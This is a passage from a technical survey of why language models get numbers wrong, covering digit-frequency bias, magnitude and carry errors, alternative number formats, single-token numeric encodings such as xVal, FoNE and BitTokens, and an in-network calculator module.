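Models may get some digits wrong because certain digits occur more often than others in text. According to Benford's law, in many kinds of data a number's leading digit is d with probability log10(1 + 1/d), which is about 30 per cent for 1 and less than 5 per cent for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found a similar imbalance in a 22-terabyte collection of training text.

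They then tested six open models on seven kinds of problem, chosen so that all ten digits were equally common in the correct answers. The models wrote too many low digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12 per cent of the digits instead of the expected 10 per cent. The imbalance was stronger in the first wrong digit of each incorrect answer, so when this model made a mistake, it tended to write a digit common in its training text.

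To find out whether this preference causes errors, the researchers switched off the 0.01 per cent of neurons that most strongly favoured the digit 1. Qwen2.5-7B then solved some linear equations that it had previously got wrong, amounting to 5.05 per cent of all the equations. But its accuracy rose by only 0.68 percentage points, so it must have failed on more than 4 per cent of the equations that it had previously got right, again as a share of the total. Across four models and four tasks, accuracy changed by between −1.42 and +1.34 percentage points. These models do prefer low digits, but the experiment gives little reason to think that this causes many of their errors.

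Shao and colleagues show an example in which a favoured digit changes the size of a number. A model simplified an equation to 366k = 5856 and wrote that k = 161, when the answer is 16. It had added a 1 where the number should have ended. The leading digits are right, but the extra digit makes the answer about ten times too large, as the third premise predicts. With the neurons switched off, the model wrote 16. Most of the bias has smaller effects. For example, writing a 1 in place of the 9 in 9,400 gives 1,400, which is far too small but still has four digits.

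### A missing hundred

Fixing the place values in advance did not make it rare for Gemini 3.7 Flash to miscount by exactly 100. In one version of their experiment, Dai and Fan asked for four digits separated by spaces, with leading zeros, so that 142 becomes 0 1 4 2 and the second digit always stands for hundreds. This format should have made the error rare if the model lost the hundred because the number's length was still undecided. But the model still wrote 0 1 9 9 for 299, for example, and such answers made up a slightly larger share of its errors than with ordinary numerals.

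The rest of the count was usually correct. When asked only for the last digit, the model was right in 233 of 240 trials with up to 479 items, far more than the number at which its full counts became unreliable.

The missing hundred therefore can't come from writing the final answer, but it could still come from the model's reasoning text, which has a median length of about 1,800 tokens. Dai and Fan also tested models that answer immediately, but none of them could count far enough for the same error to appear. One of them, Gemma 4 26B, made a similar but smaller error. Its most common wrong answer was ten too low, whether it answered in numerals (11 of 49 errors) or in words (14 of 42).

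### Wrong scale, wrong alignment or wrong digit

The table sorts the errors by what is wrong with the number.

| Error | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Runaway answer | 9991234000 for 1234 | scale |
| Number ends too early or too late | 161 for 16 | scale |
| Misaligned sum | 5679006 or 567900 for 679011 | alignment |
| Fourth digit after grouping from the left | 11871536 for 11831536 | alignment |
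| Decimals of different lengths | 9.11 judged larger than 9.9 | alignment |
| Close carry | 302 for 402 | digit |
| Preference for low digits | 1,400 for 9,400 | digit |
| Missing hundred | 199 for 299 | digit |

Only errors of scale fit the third premise. Bie and colleagues' figures put a rough upper limit on how common they are in addition. If a model wrote the correct digits but omitted or added one at the end, the answer wouldn't match a shifted sum and would only occasionally pass the test for a close-carry error. Nearly all such answers must therefore be among the errors that misalignment and close carries don't explain, so errors of scale make up at most about 8 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 12 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's and 37 per cent of GPT-5's. The true shares are probably lower, because the unexplained errors also include ordinary wrong digits.

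Some runaway errors don't fit the premise well either. The sum of two 50-digit numbers has 50 or 51 digits, so a model that writes thousands of digits is better described as failing to stop than as misjudging the size of the answer.

Misalignments are not counted here as errors of magnitude, because they don't fit the late-magnitude explanation. That explanation predicts correct leading digits followed by the wrong number of places. In a misaligned sum, the leading digits are wrong because the model has added digits with different place values. The model has misread the question, so giving it the length of the answer would not prevent the error. Counting misalignments would make the limits much higher, since they are the majority of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors.

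Adding two numbers of equal length is an easy test of magnitude, because the answer can only have one of two lengths. Errors of scale could make up a larger share of the mistakes in products, unit conversions and very small decimals, where there are more ways to get the power of ten wrong.

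## Writing the magnitude first, or the last digit first

According to the fourth premise, a model that determines a number's magnitude earlier should make fewer magnitude errors. Researchers can test this by changing the order in which a model writes the parts of a number. Here is 4,700 in the formats they have proposed.

| Format | 4,700 becomes | When the order of magnitude is definite |
|---|---|---|
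| Ordinary digits | `4` `7` `0` `0` | when the number ends |
| Digit count first | `4` `:` `4` `7` `0` `0` | before the first digit |
| Exponent first | `+` `E1` `4` `7` `0` | before the first digit |
| Exponent last | `+` `4` `7` `0` `E1` | after the last digit |
| Suffix on each group of three | `4k` `700` | with the first token |
| Digits reversed | `0` `0` `7` `4` | when the number ends |
| Order of magnitude only | one token for 1,000 to 10,000 | with the only token |

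In the two exponent formats, E1 means "times 10^1", so 470 with E1 is 4,700. If the late-magnitude explanation is right, models should do worse when the exponent comes last than when it comes first, and reversing the digits should also reduce accuracy.

### A digit count in front

NumeroLogic, the digit-count format of Schwartz and colleagues, puts two counts before a decimal number. For example, 3.14 becomes 1.2:3.14, where 1.2 means one digit before the point and two after it. Software adds the counts to the input and removes them from the output.

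The researchers first trained NanoGPT, a small GPT-style network, from scratch on five tasks at once. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each task separately. The numbers had up to three digits for NanoGPT and five for Llama-2, except in multiplication, where they had up to two for NanoGPT and three for Llama-2. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | NanoGPT, plain | NanoGPT, with counts | Llama-2-7B, plain | Llama-2-7B, with counts |
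|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 88.37 | 99.96 | 99.86 | 100.0 |
| Subtraction | 73.76 | 97.20 | 99.60 | 99.93 |
| Multiplication | 13.81 | 28.94 | 34.20 | 35.33 |
| Addition of decimals | – | – | 91.40 | 94.43 |
| Subtraction of decimals | – | – | 88.76 | 92.73 |
| Multiplication of decimals | – | – | 24.73 | 31.03 |
| Sine | 30.59 | 34.59 | 25.06 | 28.13 |
| Square root | 22.13 | 26.66 | 13.00 | 17.16 |

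Accuracy rose on every task, but a digit count can help in two ways. A count in the question gives the model each digit's place value before the digit arrives, while a count in the answer makes the model determine the number's length before it writes the first digit. Only the second effect is relevant to the fourth premise.

Schwartz and colleagues separated the two effects for three-digit addition in NanoGPT:

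| | Answer without count | Answer with count |
|---|---|---|
| Question without counts | 88.37 | 89.34 |
| Question with counts | 98.05 | 99.78 |

Adding digit counts only to the question raised accuracy by almost ten percentage points, while adding one only to the answer raised it by one point. (These are the paper's figures, although its text describes the count in the answer as having the stronger effect.) Adding a count to the answer helped more when the question already had counts, reducing the error rate from 1.95 to 0.22 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore came from reading the numbers correctly, though a model that reads them correctly may still gain a little from stating the answer's length first.

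The results for sine and square root suggest that some of the gain is unrelated to magnitude. In the NanoGPT version of these tasks, the answers have one digit before the point and up to four after it. The count in front is therefore nearly always 1.4 and carries almost no information, yet accuracy rose by four to five points.

As with commas, the extra tokens themselves might explain such gains. When Schwartz and colleagues replaced the added tokens with spaces in decimal multiplication on Llama-2, accuracy was 24.37 per cent, about the same as with no added tokens. Spaces at random positions raised it to 27.76 per cent, still below the 31.03 per cent with counts. The content of the counts therefore seems to matter in this task.

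Llama-2 also gained most on decimal multiplication, improving by 6.3 points against 1.1 for whole numbers. A model that multiplies decimals has to place the point, and the count makes it do so in advance. The larger gain fits the fourth premise, but it could also come from the model reading the question more accurately. Schwartz and colleagues don't say how many of the original errors were misplaced points, so we can't tell from these figures which explanation is right.

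They also continued Llama-2's general training on web text with counts added to all numbers. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, rose by 0.5 per cent overall and by 1.16 per cent on tasks containing numbers. Since the model only has to choose an option, here too the benefit must come mainly from reading numbers.

### Exponent first or exponent last

Song and Bahri put the exponent before the mantissa. With one digit for the exponent and three for the mantissa, they write 4,700 as `+` `+` `3` `4` `7` `0`. The first sign is the number's, the second is the exponent's, and the 3 is the order of magnitude. Older formats, such as those in François Charton's 2022 work on transformers that learn linear algebra, put the mantissa first.

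The older order, which puts the scale last, is still in use. Otte, Franke and Hutter (2026), in *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-Training Alignment*, train a model to write formulas that fit a dataset. The model writes −0.0421 as `neg` `4` `2` `1` `e-` `2`. Its numbers only have to be roughly right, because a conventional optimiser refines them afterwards.

Song and Bahri found that their format predicts numbers about as well as a standard regression network, which outputs a single value directly. They didn't try putting the exponent last. Song, Li and colleagues (2024) compared the two orders directly in *OmniPred*, an earlier Google study. They trained a 200-million-parameter model from scratch to read a text description of an experiment, such as the settings of a machine-learning model, and predict the measured result.

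The AutoML benchmark consists of real tuning records from Google, and the BBOB benchmark consists of artificial test functions. The researchers trained either a separate model for each set of experiments (single-task) or one model on many sets (multi-task). The error in the table is the average distance from the correct value, divided by the range of values in that set and capped at 1.

| Format | AutoML, single-task | AutoML, multi-task | BBOB, single-task | BBOB, multi-task |
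|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent last | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Exponent first | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Exponent last, whole mantissa in one token | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.01 |

Putting the exponent first never improved results. The only difference, 0.21 against 0.24, favours putting the exponent last, but it is small and the paper doesn't report the spread across repeated runs. When data was scarce, merging the mantissa into a single token did far more harm, because the model then had to learn roughly 18,000 separate mantissas.

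This result counts against the fourth premise. When the exponent comes last, the model settles the magnitude as late as possible. After writing all the digits of 470, it could still put the number in the billionths or the billions. If writing digits before settling the magnitude caused errors, this format should have produced them.

Probability theory gives a reason why it need not. For an exponent e and a mantissa m,

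p(e, m) = p(e) · p(m|e) = p(m) · p(e|m)

so a model can express the same distribution over numbers in either order. Suppose it is torn between 980 and 1,020. With the exponent first, it picks 2 or 3 and then has to match it with 9.80 or 1.02. With the exponent last, it picks the digits and then has to match them with 2 or 3. A mismatch gives 9,800 or 102 in both formats. The order matters only if one of the two matching steps is harder to learn, and with plenty of data any such difference disappeared.

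However, the OmniPred comparison could miss a difference in outliers between the two formats, because each prediction was the median of 64 samples, which hardly changes if a few samples have the wrong exponent. Song and colleagues did see extreme outliers, which they trace to wrong exponents or significant digits. When they averaged the samples instead of taking the median, the multi-task error on AutoML rose from 0.15 to 0.23. They report the averaged result only for the exponent-last format, so the exponent-first format might still produce fewer outliers.

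The comparison also doesn't test for errors in length. Both formats use a fixed number of tokens for each number, so the model can't stop too early or too late. In addition, each model learned its format from scratch, with no earlier format to unlearn. The comparison therefore shows that writing the exponent late does no harm to a model trained to do so, but it doesn't show that ordinary notation does no harm.

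A wrong exponent still causes outliers in Song and Bahri's format. To limit them, they used a technique from coding theory, training the model to write the whole number several times and taking a majority vote at each position, so that two correct exponents override a wrong one. This substantially reduced the error of averaged predictions, but too many repetitions seemed to make the format harder to learn.

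### Predicting only the order of magnitude

Thawani, Pujara and Kalyan (2023) give better support for the fourth premise in *Estimating Numbers without Regression*. They fine-tuned BERT, a model that fills gaps in text, on sentences with a missing number, such as one about tigers' weight in pounds. One version had a single token for each order of magnitude, so 600 and 750 shared the token for 100 to 1,000. The table gives the percentage of predictions with the correct order of magnitude.

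| What the model predicts | Financial news | Mostly prices | Scientific articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word-piece tokens | 63.6 | 29.1 | 68.0 |
| One token per digit | 52.2 | 33.0 | 55.1 |
| Scientific notation, mantissa first | 52.5 | – | 71.1 |
| Order of magnitude only | 74.4 | 57.1 | 81.2 |
| Exponent, then a continuous mantissa | 74.6 | 57.5 | 81.2 |

The dash marks a model that failed to produce a valid number at least half the time. Predicting the order of magnitude separately raised accuracy by 11 to 28 points over using ordinary tokens. The older method in the last row, which chooses the exponent first and then estimates the mantissa, predicted exponents just as well.

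The order of writing probably didn't cause this gain. BERT doesn't write from left to right as GPT-style models do. The single-token version also learned only the order of magnitude, while the others had to learn up to 17 tokens per number, most of which hardly affect its size. The experiment shows that a model can estimate sizes better when its training concentrates on size. A model with only order-of-magnitude tokens can't write 4,700, and Thawani and colleagues say their method is unlikely to suit exact arithmetic.

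### A scale marker on every group

Chetverina's triadic suffixes keep all the digits and mark the scale within the number. The marker can be its own token, which needs only ten new tokens, or part of a combined token such as `4k`, which needs up to 10,000. The combined token `4k` places the number between 4,000 and 5,000 at once. With separate tokens, a model that has written `4` could still be writing 4, 4,000 or 4 million until it writes the `k`.

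Digits after the decimal point also get markers: the first three carry one p, the next three carry two, and so on. For example, 0.0047 becomes `0` `.` `004p` `700pp`. The added zeros make 0.1 and 0.100 identical, which helps with comparisons but loses information where trailing zeros indicate precision. Chetverina suggests an optional extra token to restore that information.

The scheme is still untested, and the NumeroLogic results support it only indirectly. They suggest that marking place value helps a model read numbers, and these suffixes also mark place value.

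### Last digit first

Reversing the digits addresses the carry problem instead. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained NanoGPT to write sums starting with the units digit, so the answer to 128 + 367 is written as 594 rather than 495. As in addition on paper, each step needs only two digits and a carry, however long the numbers are.

The researchers prove that an algorithm that writes the leading digit first must, in the worst case, have access to every digit of both numbers before it writes anything. For most random sums, one or two columns of lookahead are enough, as the column sums showed.

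With 10,000 training examples of numbers up to three digits, NanoGPT got 87.2 per cent of sums right in the ordinary format and 99.97 per cent in the reversed format. About 2,500 examples were enough to learn the reversed format. As the task grew to ten digits, the ordinary format needed more and more examples, while the reversed format needed about as many as before.

The comparison slightly favours the reversed format, because only the reversed examples had a dollar sign at each end. Lee and colleagues had noticed earlier that padding all numbers to equal length improved both formats, and that a single symbol worked as well as padding. Part of the 13-point gap may therefore come from the dollar signs. The small-model version of NumeroLogic puts braces around every number, which might also explain some of its gain on sines and square roots.

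In another experiment, the researchers replaced the first two digits of a three-digit answer with random wrong ones and let the model write the third. In the reversed format, the third digit was correct 81 per cent of the time and never off by more than one, which is the most a wrong carry can change it. In the ordinary format, it was correct only 50 per cent of the time, even though the units digit of a sum doesn't depend on the digits before it. When the second digit was off by just one, as in a typical carry error, the ordinary format did better, with the third digit correct 99.9 per cent of the time against 90.5 per cent in the reversed format.

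Reversing the digits delays the magnitude even further. After `0` `0` `7`, the number could be 700, 4,700 or 94,700, so neither the leading digit nor the length is known. In ordinary order, a model that has written 470 has at least fixed the leading digits. Writing a digit count first has the opposite effect to reversal, because it fixes the number's size at the start.

Reversed sums were nearly perfect, which is strong evidence that ordinary sums did not fail because the magnitude came late. The errors that reversal removed were more probably wrong carries. A format could combine both remedies by writing the digit count first and then the digits in reverse, so that 4,700 becomes 4:0074. But near a power of ten the count depends on the carries, so the model would again have to work out carries before writing the digits, which reversal was meant to avoid.

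### Models still learn the leading digits first

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a network of the same kind and size as Lee's on sums of four numbers up to 999 and measured the error rate for each digit during training. The network learned the thousands first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units, the reverse of what we would expect if the units were the easy part of a sum. It learned the digits in this order whether it wrote the answer forwards or backwards, and it learned faster when it wrote forwards.

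They attribute this to training picking up the simplest correlations first. If one of the four numbers begins with a 9, the sum is more likely to be large, so a single input digit helps predict the thousands digit. A single units digit doesn't help predict the last digit of the sum, because the other three units digits are random and every result remains equally likely. The units digit becomes informative only once the carry is known. For example, if the units column carries a 3, its digits add up to between 30 and 36, so the last digit of the sum can only be between 0 and 6.

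To test this, Zhao and colleagues trained the network on reversed answers but gave it no feedback on the thousands digit, which it writes last. After 800,000 training steps, it still got each of the other three digits wrong about 90 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. But when they replaced the units digit with a random one, the network still learned the higher digits.

With the reversed format, the network's errors early in training ranged up to several hundred in either direction. Later, most were within 100, and then within about 20. The network learned the approximate size of the sum first, even though it wrote the high digits last. Larger networks and the pretrained model Pythia-1B also learned the high digits first. In multiplication by a one-digit number, however, the network learned the digits from both ends.

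The two studies reached different conclusions about which order is easier to learn, but they measured different things. Lee and colleagues counted the examples needed to learn to add two numbers, while Zhao and colleagues followed training on sums of four numbers. Two units digits form only 100 combinations, which a small network can learn quickly, while four form 10,000, and knowing any three of them gives no information about the last digit of the sum. In ordinary order, the network has also written the tens digit before it reaches the units, and can use it to infer the carry. This may be why reversal helped with two numbers and not with four, though neither study tested this explanation.

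### What the formats cost

Llama-2 writes 4700 with four tokens. NumeroLogic adds a digit count and three markers, bringing the total to eight. The proportion of extra tokens falls for longer numbers, but most numbers in ordinary text are short. Exponent formats have a fixed length, so they use as many tokens for 5 as for 4700, and they round any number with more digits than the mantissa allows. Reversing the digits adds almost no tokens, but readers have to wait until the whole number is written before software can put it in the usual order.

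A greater problem is that existing models learned numbers from ordinary text. Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-3 on reversed sums gave worse results than using ordinary ones, the opposite of what they saw in networks trained from scratch. Small details of a new format can also matter. When Schwartz and colleagues gave Llama-2 a separate new token for each possible digit count, its accuracy on whole-number multiplication fell to 33.56 per cent, slightly below the 34.20 per cent without any count. They suspect that some of these tokens were too rare in the training data for the model to learn.

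A digit count can also disagree with the digits that follow it. If a model writes 4:470, either the count is wrong or a digit is missing. NumeroLogic discards the count and keeps 470, so a wrong count does no harm if it doesn't affect the digits, but a missing digit goes unnoticed. Schwartz and colleagues suggest using such disagreements to detect errors, but didn't try it. Triadic suffixes would allow a similar check, because a group marked m must be followed by one marked k. A format with a single exponent doesn't allow one, because `+` `E2` `4` `7` `0` is a valid way to write 47,000.

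## Representing a whole number as one token

A more radical remedy is to stop writing numbers digit by digit. The model writes a placeholder token, [NUM], in place of each number, and an extra output layer called a number head supplies the value. One step produces both the digits and the order of magnitude, so the model doesn't have to write leading digits before settling the magnitude or decide when to stop. If late magnitude decisions caused most numerical errors, single-token numbers should be more accurate than digit tokens, whatever encoding the single tokens use.

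This approach is usually meant to reduce computation. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) tested language models from 2025 on calculations with up to 15 significant digits. With high reasoning, GPT-5 got 97.8 per cent of products exactly right but generated an average of 8,749 tokens per problem. With minimal reasoning, it averaged 21 tokens and got 14.2 per cent right.

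A single-token encoding has to turn a value into a vector the model can process, and turn the model's activations back into a value. Researchers have proposed three main ways to do this.

### One vector, scaled by the value

*xVal* (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023) introduces the simplest encoding. Software replaces every number in the text with the token [NUM] and keeps the values in a separate list. The model has one learned vector for [NUM] and multiplies it by each number's value, so the vector for 4,700 is ten times as long as the one for 470. When the model predicts [NUM] as its next token, the number head outputs a single value. Training minimises the squared difference between this value and the correct one.

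This works only if the values are small, because transformers repeatedly normalise their activations (rescale each vector to a standard length), which erases the differences between very long vectors. Kreitner and colleagues give the usable range as −5 to 5. If the largest number in the data is 10,000, then 4,700 becomes 2.35, 4,701 becomes 2.3505 and 4.7 becomes 0.00235. Large differences in size remain easy to detect, but differences in the last digits become very small.

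Golkar and colleagues measured this loss of precision by having models look up a number between −3 and 3 in a short dictionary. xVal had the lowest mean squared error, 0.003, but reproduced three significant figures correctly only 6 per cent of the time. The FP15 format, which has a separate vocabulary entry for each of 28,800 combinations of sign, digits and exponent, had an error of 0.007 and was right 99.9 per cent of the time. xVal therefore typically gets the size right and the digits wrong, which is the opposite of the error that the late-magnitude explanation predicts.

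That is acceptable for measurements. When the researchers trained small models to forecast temperatures at weather stations, xVal had a slightly lower error than FP15 (1.75 against 2.14) and took about half as long to train. Formats with separate tokens for digits and exponent had errors of 20 or more and often turned values near 1 into 0.1. In the data, the most common digits were 100 and the most common exponent was −3, but the two appeared together (making 0.1) much less often than 100 appeared with −2 (making 1).

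Models using FP15, which puts the digits and the exponent in one token, didn't make this mistake. This seems to support the fourth premise, but these models filled in all the missing values at once instead of from left to right. Those with separate tokens for the digits and the exponent had to choose the two separately, whereas an autoregressive model bases each token on the ones it has already written.

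xVal can cover a wider range of numbers by using several vectors, each sensitive to a different order of magnitude. The vector NUM_i gets the weight tanh(10^i · x), where tanh levels off at −1 and 1. The extra vectors tended to make predictions worse for values missing from the training data. A follow-up, *Interleaving Text and Number Embeddings to Solve Mathemathics Problems*, uses a small network to give different numbers vectors that point in different directions, to handle a wide range without cutting off large values.

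### Two coordinates per digit

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, short for Fourier Number Embedding, represent a number by its position on several circles. For a circle with period T, the coordinates of x are

φ(x, T) = (cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T))

The periods are powers of ten. For 4,700, four circles are enough:

| Period | Remainder of 4,700 | Angle | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0° | (1, 0) |
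| 100 | 0 | 0° | (1, 0) |
| 1,000 | 700 | 252° | (−0.309, −0.951) |
| 10,000 | 4,700 | 169.2° | (−0.982, 0.187) |

In theory, the largest circle alone would determine the number, but 4,700 and 4,701 are at almost the same point on it. On the smallest circle they are 36 degrees apart. Decimals need further circles with periods of 1, 0.1 and so on. The information is in the angles, so normalising the vector's length doesn't remove it.

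To produce a number, the model outputs two coordinates for each digit position. The number head compares each pair with ten points on a circle, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and picks the digit whose point is closest in direction. It decodes all positions at the same time, and the training loss is the cross-entropy averaged over positions.

The design copies the wave patterns that models develop on their own. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), models trained from scratch were worse at addition than pretrained models, but giving them the pretrained models' vectors for number tokens closed the gap.

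The encoding worked very well in small networks trained on a single operation. Zhou and colleagues' models reached 99 per cent accuracy on sums of six-digit decimals with 6,400 training examples, while models using ordinary digit and subword tokens needed 409,600. The models using this encoding answered more than 100,000 test problems in addition, subtraction and multiplication (with factors of up to four digits) without error. Zhou and colleagues report 98.4 per cent accuracy on sums of numbers with up to 50 digits.

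This encoding suits addition because adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 4,700 + 470, the angles on the circle with period 1,000 are 252° and 169.2°. Their sum is 421.2°, or 61.2° after subtracting a full turn, which represents 170, the last three digits of the correct sum, 5,170. The same rule works on every circle separately, so the model doesn't need to pass carries from one digit to the next.

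Multiplication has no such rule. Kreitner and colleagues argue mathematically that a network has to recover the digits from the angles, multiply them, handle the carries and convert the result back. They also tried encoding the logarithm of each number, which turns multiplication into adding angles but makes addition hard. Their attempts to combine both encodings in one model failed.

### The bits of a floating-point number

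Kreitner and colleagues' own encoding, BitTokens, uses the 64 bits with which computers ordinarily store decimal numbers. This format writes a number as a sign, a power of two and a significand, which plays the same role as the mantissa in scientific notation:

v = (−1)^s × (1 + f) × 2^(E − 1023)

4,700 is 1.1474609375 × 2^12, which gives the following bits.

| Part | Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
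| Sign s | 0 | positive |
| Exponent E | 10000001011 | 1,035, or 1,023 + 12 |
| Fraction f | 001001011100, then 40 zeros | 0.1474609375 |

The encoding turns each 0 into −1, keeps each 1, and adds the resulting list to the learned vector for [NUM]. It also includes the 64 bits of the reciprocal, here 1/4,700, because dividing by a number is the same as multiplying by its reciprocal. To output a number, the number head estimates a probability for each bit and writes a 1 wherever that probability exceeds 0.5.

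The model can still make magnitude errors. If it gets the last exponent bit of 4,700 wrong, it produces 2,350, and if it gets the exponent bit worth eight wrong, the result is 256 times too small. Training gives every bit the same weight, so an error in an exponent bit is penalized no more than an error in the last bit of the fraction.

The researchers derived the design from nine requirements. The table gives their own verdicts, including those on their own method.

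| Requirement | xVal | FoNE | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per number | yes | yes | yes |
| Exactly one encoding per value | yes | yes | yes |
| Reflects order and distance | yes | yes | yes |
| Covers a wide range of sizes | no | yes | yes |
| Survives normalisation | only from −5 to 5 | yes | yes |
| Works in low-precision arithmetic | no | yes | yes |
| Changes smoothly with the value | yes | yes | not strictly |
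| Can be decoded despite noise | not stated | yes | yes |
| Lets a network learn arithmetic | no | not multiplication | yes |

The exception to smoothness occurs near powers of two. In binary, 7 is 0111, 8 is 1000 and 3 is 0011. If the correct answer is 7, an answer of 8 has four wrong bits and an answer of 3 has only one, so training penalises the closer answer more. A model that is unsure between 4,095 and 4,096 can also combine the exponent of one with the fraction of the other, which gives 8,190 or 2,048. The same mismatch occurs with 980 and 1,020 in decimal exponent formats, where the answer is wrong by a factor of ten instead of two.

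### Results against digit tokens

To compare the encodings, Kreitner and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style network with 117 million parameters on up to 10 billion tokens of web text and number problems. The numbers ranged in size from 10^−14 to 10^15. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers from models trained on all these tasks together.

| Task | Three-digit tokens | Single-digit tokens | xVal | FoNE | BitTokens |
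|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 92.6 | 96.2 | 0.2 | 76.7 | 97.7 |
| Multiplication | 29.0 | 78.4 | 3.0 | 16.4 | 97.8 |
| Division | 37.9 | 51.4 | 1.3 | 13.6 | 98.2 |
| Sorting | 92.7 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 57.4 | 99.8 |

All three encodings on the right produce magnitude and digits together, but only BitTokens did better than single digits, so avoiding a late magnitude decision is evidently not enough. FoNE's result for multiplication is far below the perfect scores that Zhou and colleagues reported, probably because they used much shorter numbers and trained each model on only one operation.

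A second score in the study is roughly the share of the 15 significant digits that are right before the first error. A number wrong by a factor of ten scores close to zero. With single-digit tokens, products scored 0.893 on average. Since 78.4 per cent of them were exactly right and scored 1, the wrong ones must have averaged about 0.5. So at most about half of the wrong products were off by a factor of ten or more.

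BitTokens' lead depends on how the models are trained. They saw easy multiplication and division problems before hard ones. Without this ordering, BitTokens' multiplication score fell from 0.991 to 0.385, below the 0.484 for single-digit tokens. When each model spent its whole training budget on multiplication, single-digit tokens reached 0.964, close to BitTokens' 0.985. The gap in division stayed large, at 0.773 against 0.995, but BitTokens had the help of the reciprocal and scored only 0.351 without it.

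BitTokens did worse than digits on problems that need several operations. Even in models trained on only one task, it scored 0.534 for the mean of two to five numbers, compared with 0.965 for single digits and 0.976 for three-digit tokens. Standard deviations and powers were hard for every encoding, and BitTokens again scored below single digits. Means were easy when the numbers began with the same digits, as in 5231.41, 5231.67 and 5231.92, and hard when they differed in size, as in 0.0041, 52.31 and 8417.9.

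Kreitner and colleagues suggest that writing one digit at a time helps with such problems because it gives the model more steps, though they didn't test this directly. To write 15 digits, their six-layer network runs 15 times and can use the digits already written to work out the rest. With BitTokens, it has to finish the whole calculation in one pass.

### A calculator inside the model

*IGC* (Integrated Gated Calculator) does arithmetic with ordinary computer code that runs inside the network. The module sits after an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. When the question ends, one trained part reads the two numbers and the operation from the activations. The code computes the result exactly, and another trained part feeds the digits of the result into the activations at the following tokens. Learned weights called gates control how strongly the result affects each token, so the module can stay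 inactive when a text needs no arithmetic.

The module adds 17 million parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. On a benchmark with numbers of up to five digits, it raised accuracy on multiplication to 99 per cent, while an ordinary add-on of the same size, trained on the same data, reached 22 per cent. Accuracy rose from 95 to 99 per cent on addition and from 75 to 98 per cent on division.

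Unlike the other methods here, IGC writes its answer in ordinary tokens from left to right, but the model has the complete result before it writes the first token. IGC's accuracy shows that ordinary notation causes few errors once the model has the right value, at least for answers of up to ten digits.

The module depends heavily on how the tokenizer groups digits. To match Llama 3.1's grouping, IGC stores numbers from the left and fills the unused places at the end with a special symbol. The code calculates the magnitude from the position of the first such symbol. A version that stored numbers from the right often failed to learn the task or did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

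IGC also has a fixed maximum length, handles one calculation per question and needs training examples labelled with the right operation. Its tests used simple templates such as "What is 892 - 8?", so they don't show whether it could pick the right calculation out of a longer text.

### What a single value leaves out

Representing each number as a single token rules out termination errors and uses far fewer tokens. In Kreitner and colleagues' test, an addition problem and its answer took about 49 tokens with single-digit tokens and about 8 with BitTokens.

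An encoding that stores only a number's value can't distinguish 007 from 7 or 4.70 from 4.7, although the zeros matter in a product code or a measurement. The 64-bit format is accurate to 15 to 17 significant digits, so it would round a 20-digit account number. The software also has to identify numbers in the text, and the pattern BitTokens uses for this doesn't recognise commas within numbers or scientific notation, so it would split both 4,700 and 4.7e3. Kreitner and colleagues describe formatting and the right number of decimals as unsolved, and suggest separate tokens for whole numbers and decimals.

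Years and dates have meanings beyond their values. Zhou and colleagues argue that the later layers of a model can supply the meaning of a number such as 1789, but they report no experiment that tests this.

Uncertainty is a more basic problem. Suppose 470 and 4,700 are equally likely to come next. A model using ordinary tokens can give each a probability of one half. xVal outputs a single value, and the average, 2,585, minimizes the expected squared error. In FoNE, the thousands digit is either 0 or 4, and the best single point on the circle lies halfway between them, at 2. In BitTokens, the exponents end in 0111 for 470 and 1011 for 4,700. If the model sets the two uncertain bits separately, it may write 0011, which gives a number between 16 and 32, or 1111, which gives one above 65,000. The published tests use arithmetic problems, which have one right answer, so they don't show how often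 this would happen in ordinary text.

Golkar and colleagues suspect that uncertainty caused xVal's worst result. When models had to infer a planet's mass from its orbit, xVal's mean squared error was 1.33, while two multi-token formats had errors of about 0.33. The masses were spread evenly between 1 and 5, so a model that always output 3 would have an error of 4²/12, or 1.33. xVal had apparently learned nothing about individual planets. Being limited to one output value can't explain this, because the average of the likely values minimizes mean squared error, and that average is a single number. The researchers propose a number head that outputs several overlapping bell curves, which would let the model represent uncertainty but might not fix this failure.

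The compute needed for training is another obstacle. xVal, FoNE and BitTokens change both how a model reads numbers and how it produces them, and their main experiments trained small models from scratch. Ni estimates that adding xVal to an existing model would take about as much compute as training it again. IGC avoids this by leaving the original model unchanged.

No large general-purpose model is known to use any of these methods, but related encodings appear in specialised research systems. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026) uses sines and cosines to feed prices into a language model that recommends products. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) combines circles like FoNE's with a separate signal for the number's logarithm. One version keeps the written digits in the input by adding the resulting vector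 to the ordinary text tokens instead of replacing them.

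## Training losses that account for a number's value

Number heads require a model to learn a new way of reading and writing numbers. A simpler remedy keeps numbers as digits and changes only the training loss, to address another suspected cause of numerical errors. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct token, so it does not account for how far a wrong digit is from the right one or for the digit's place value.

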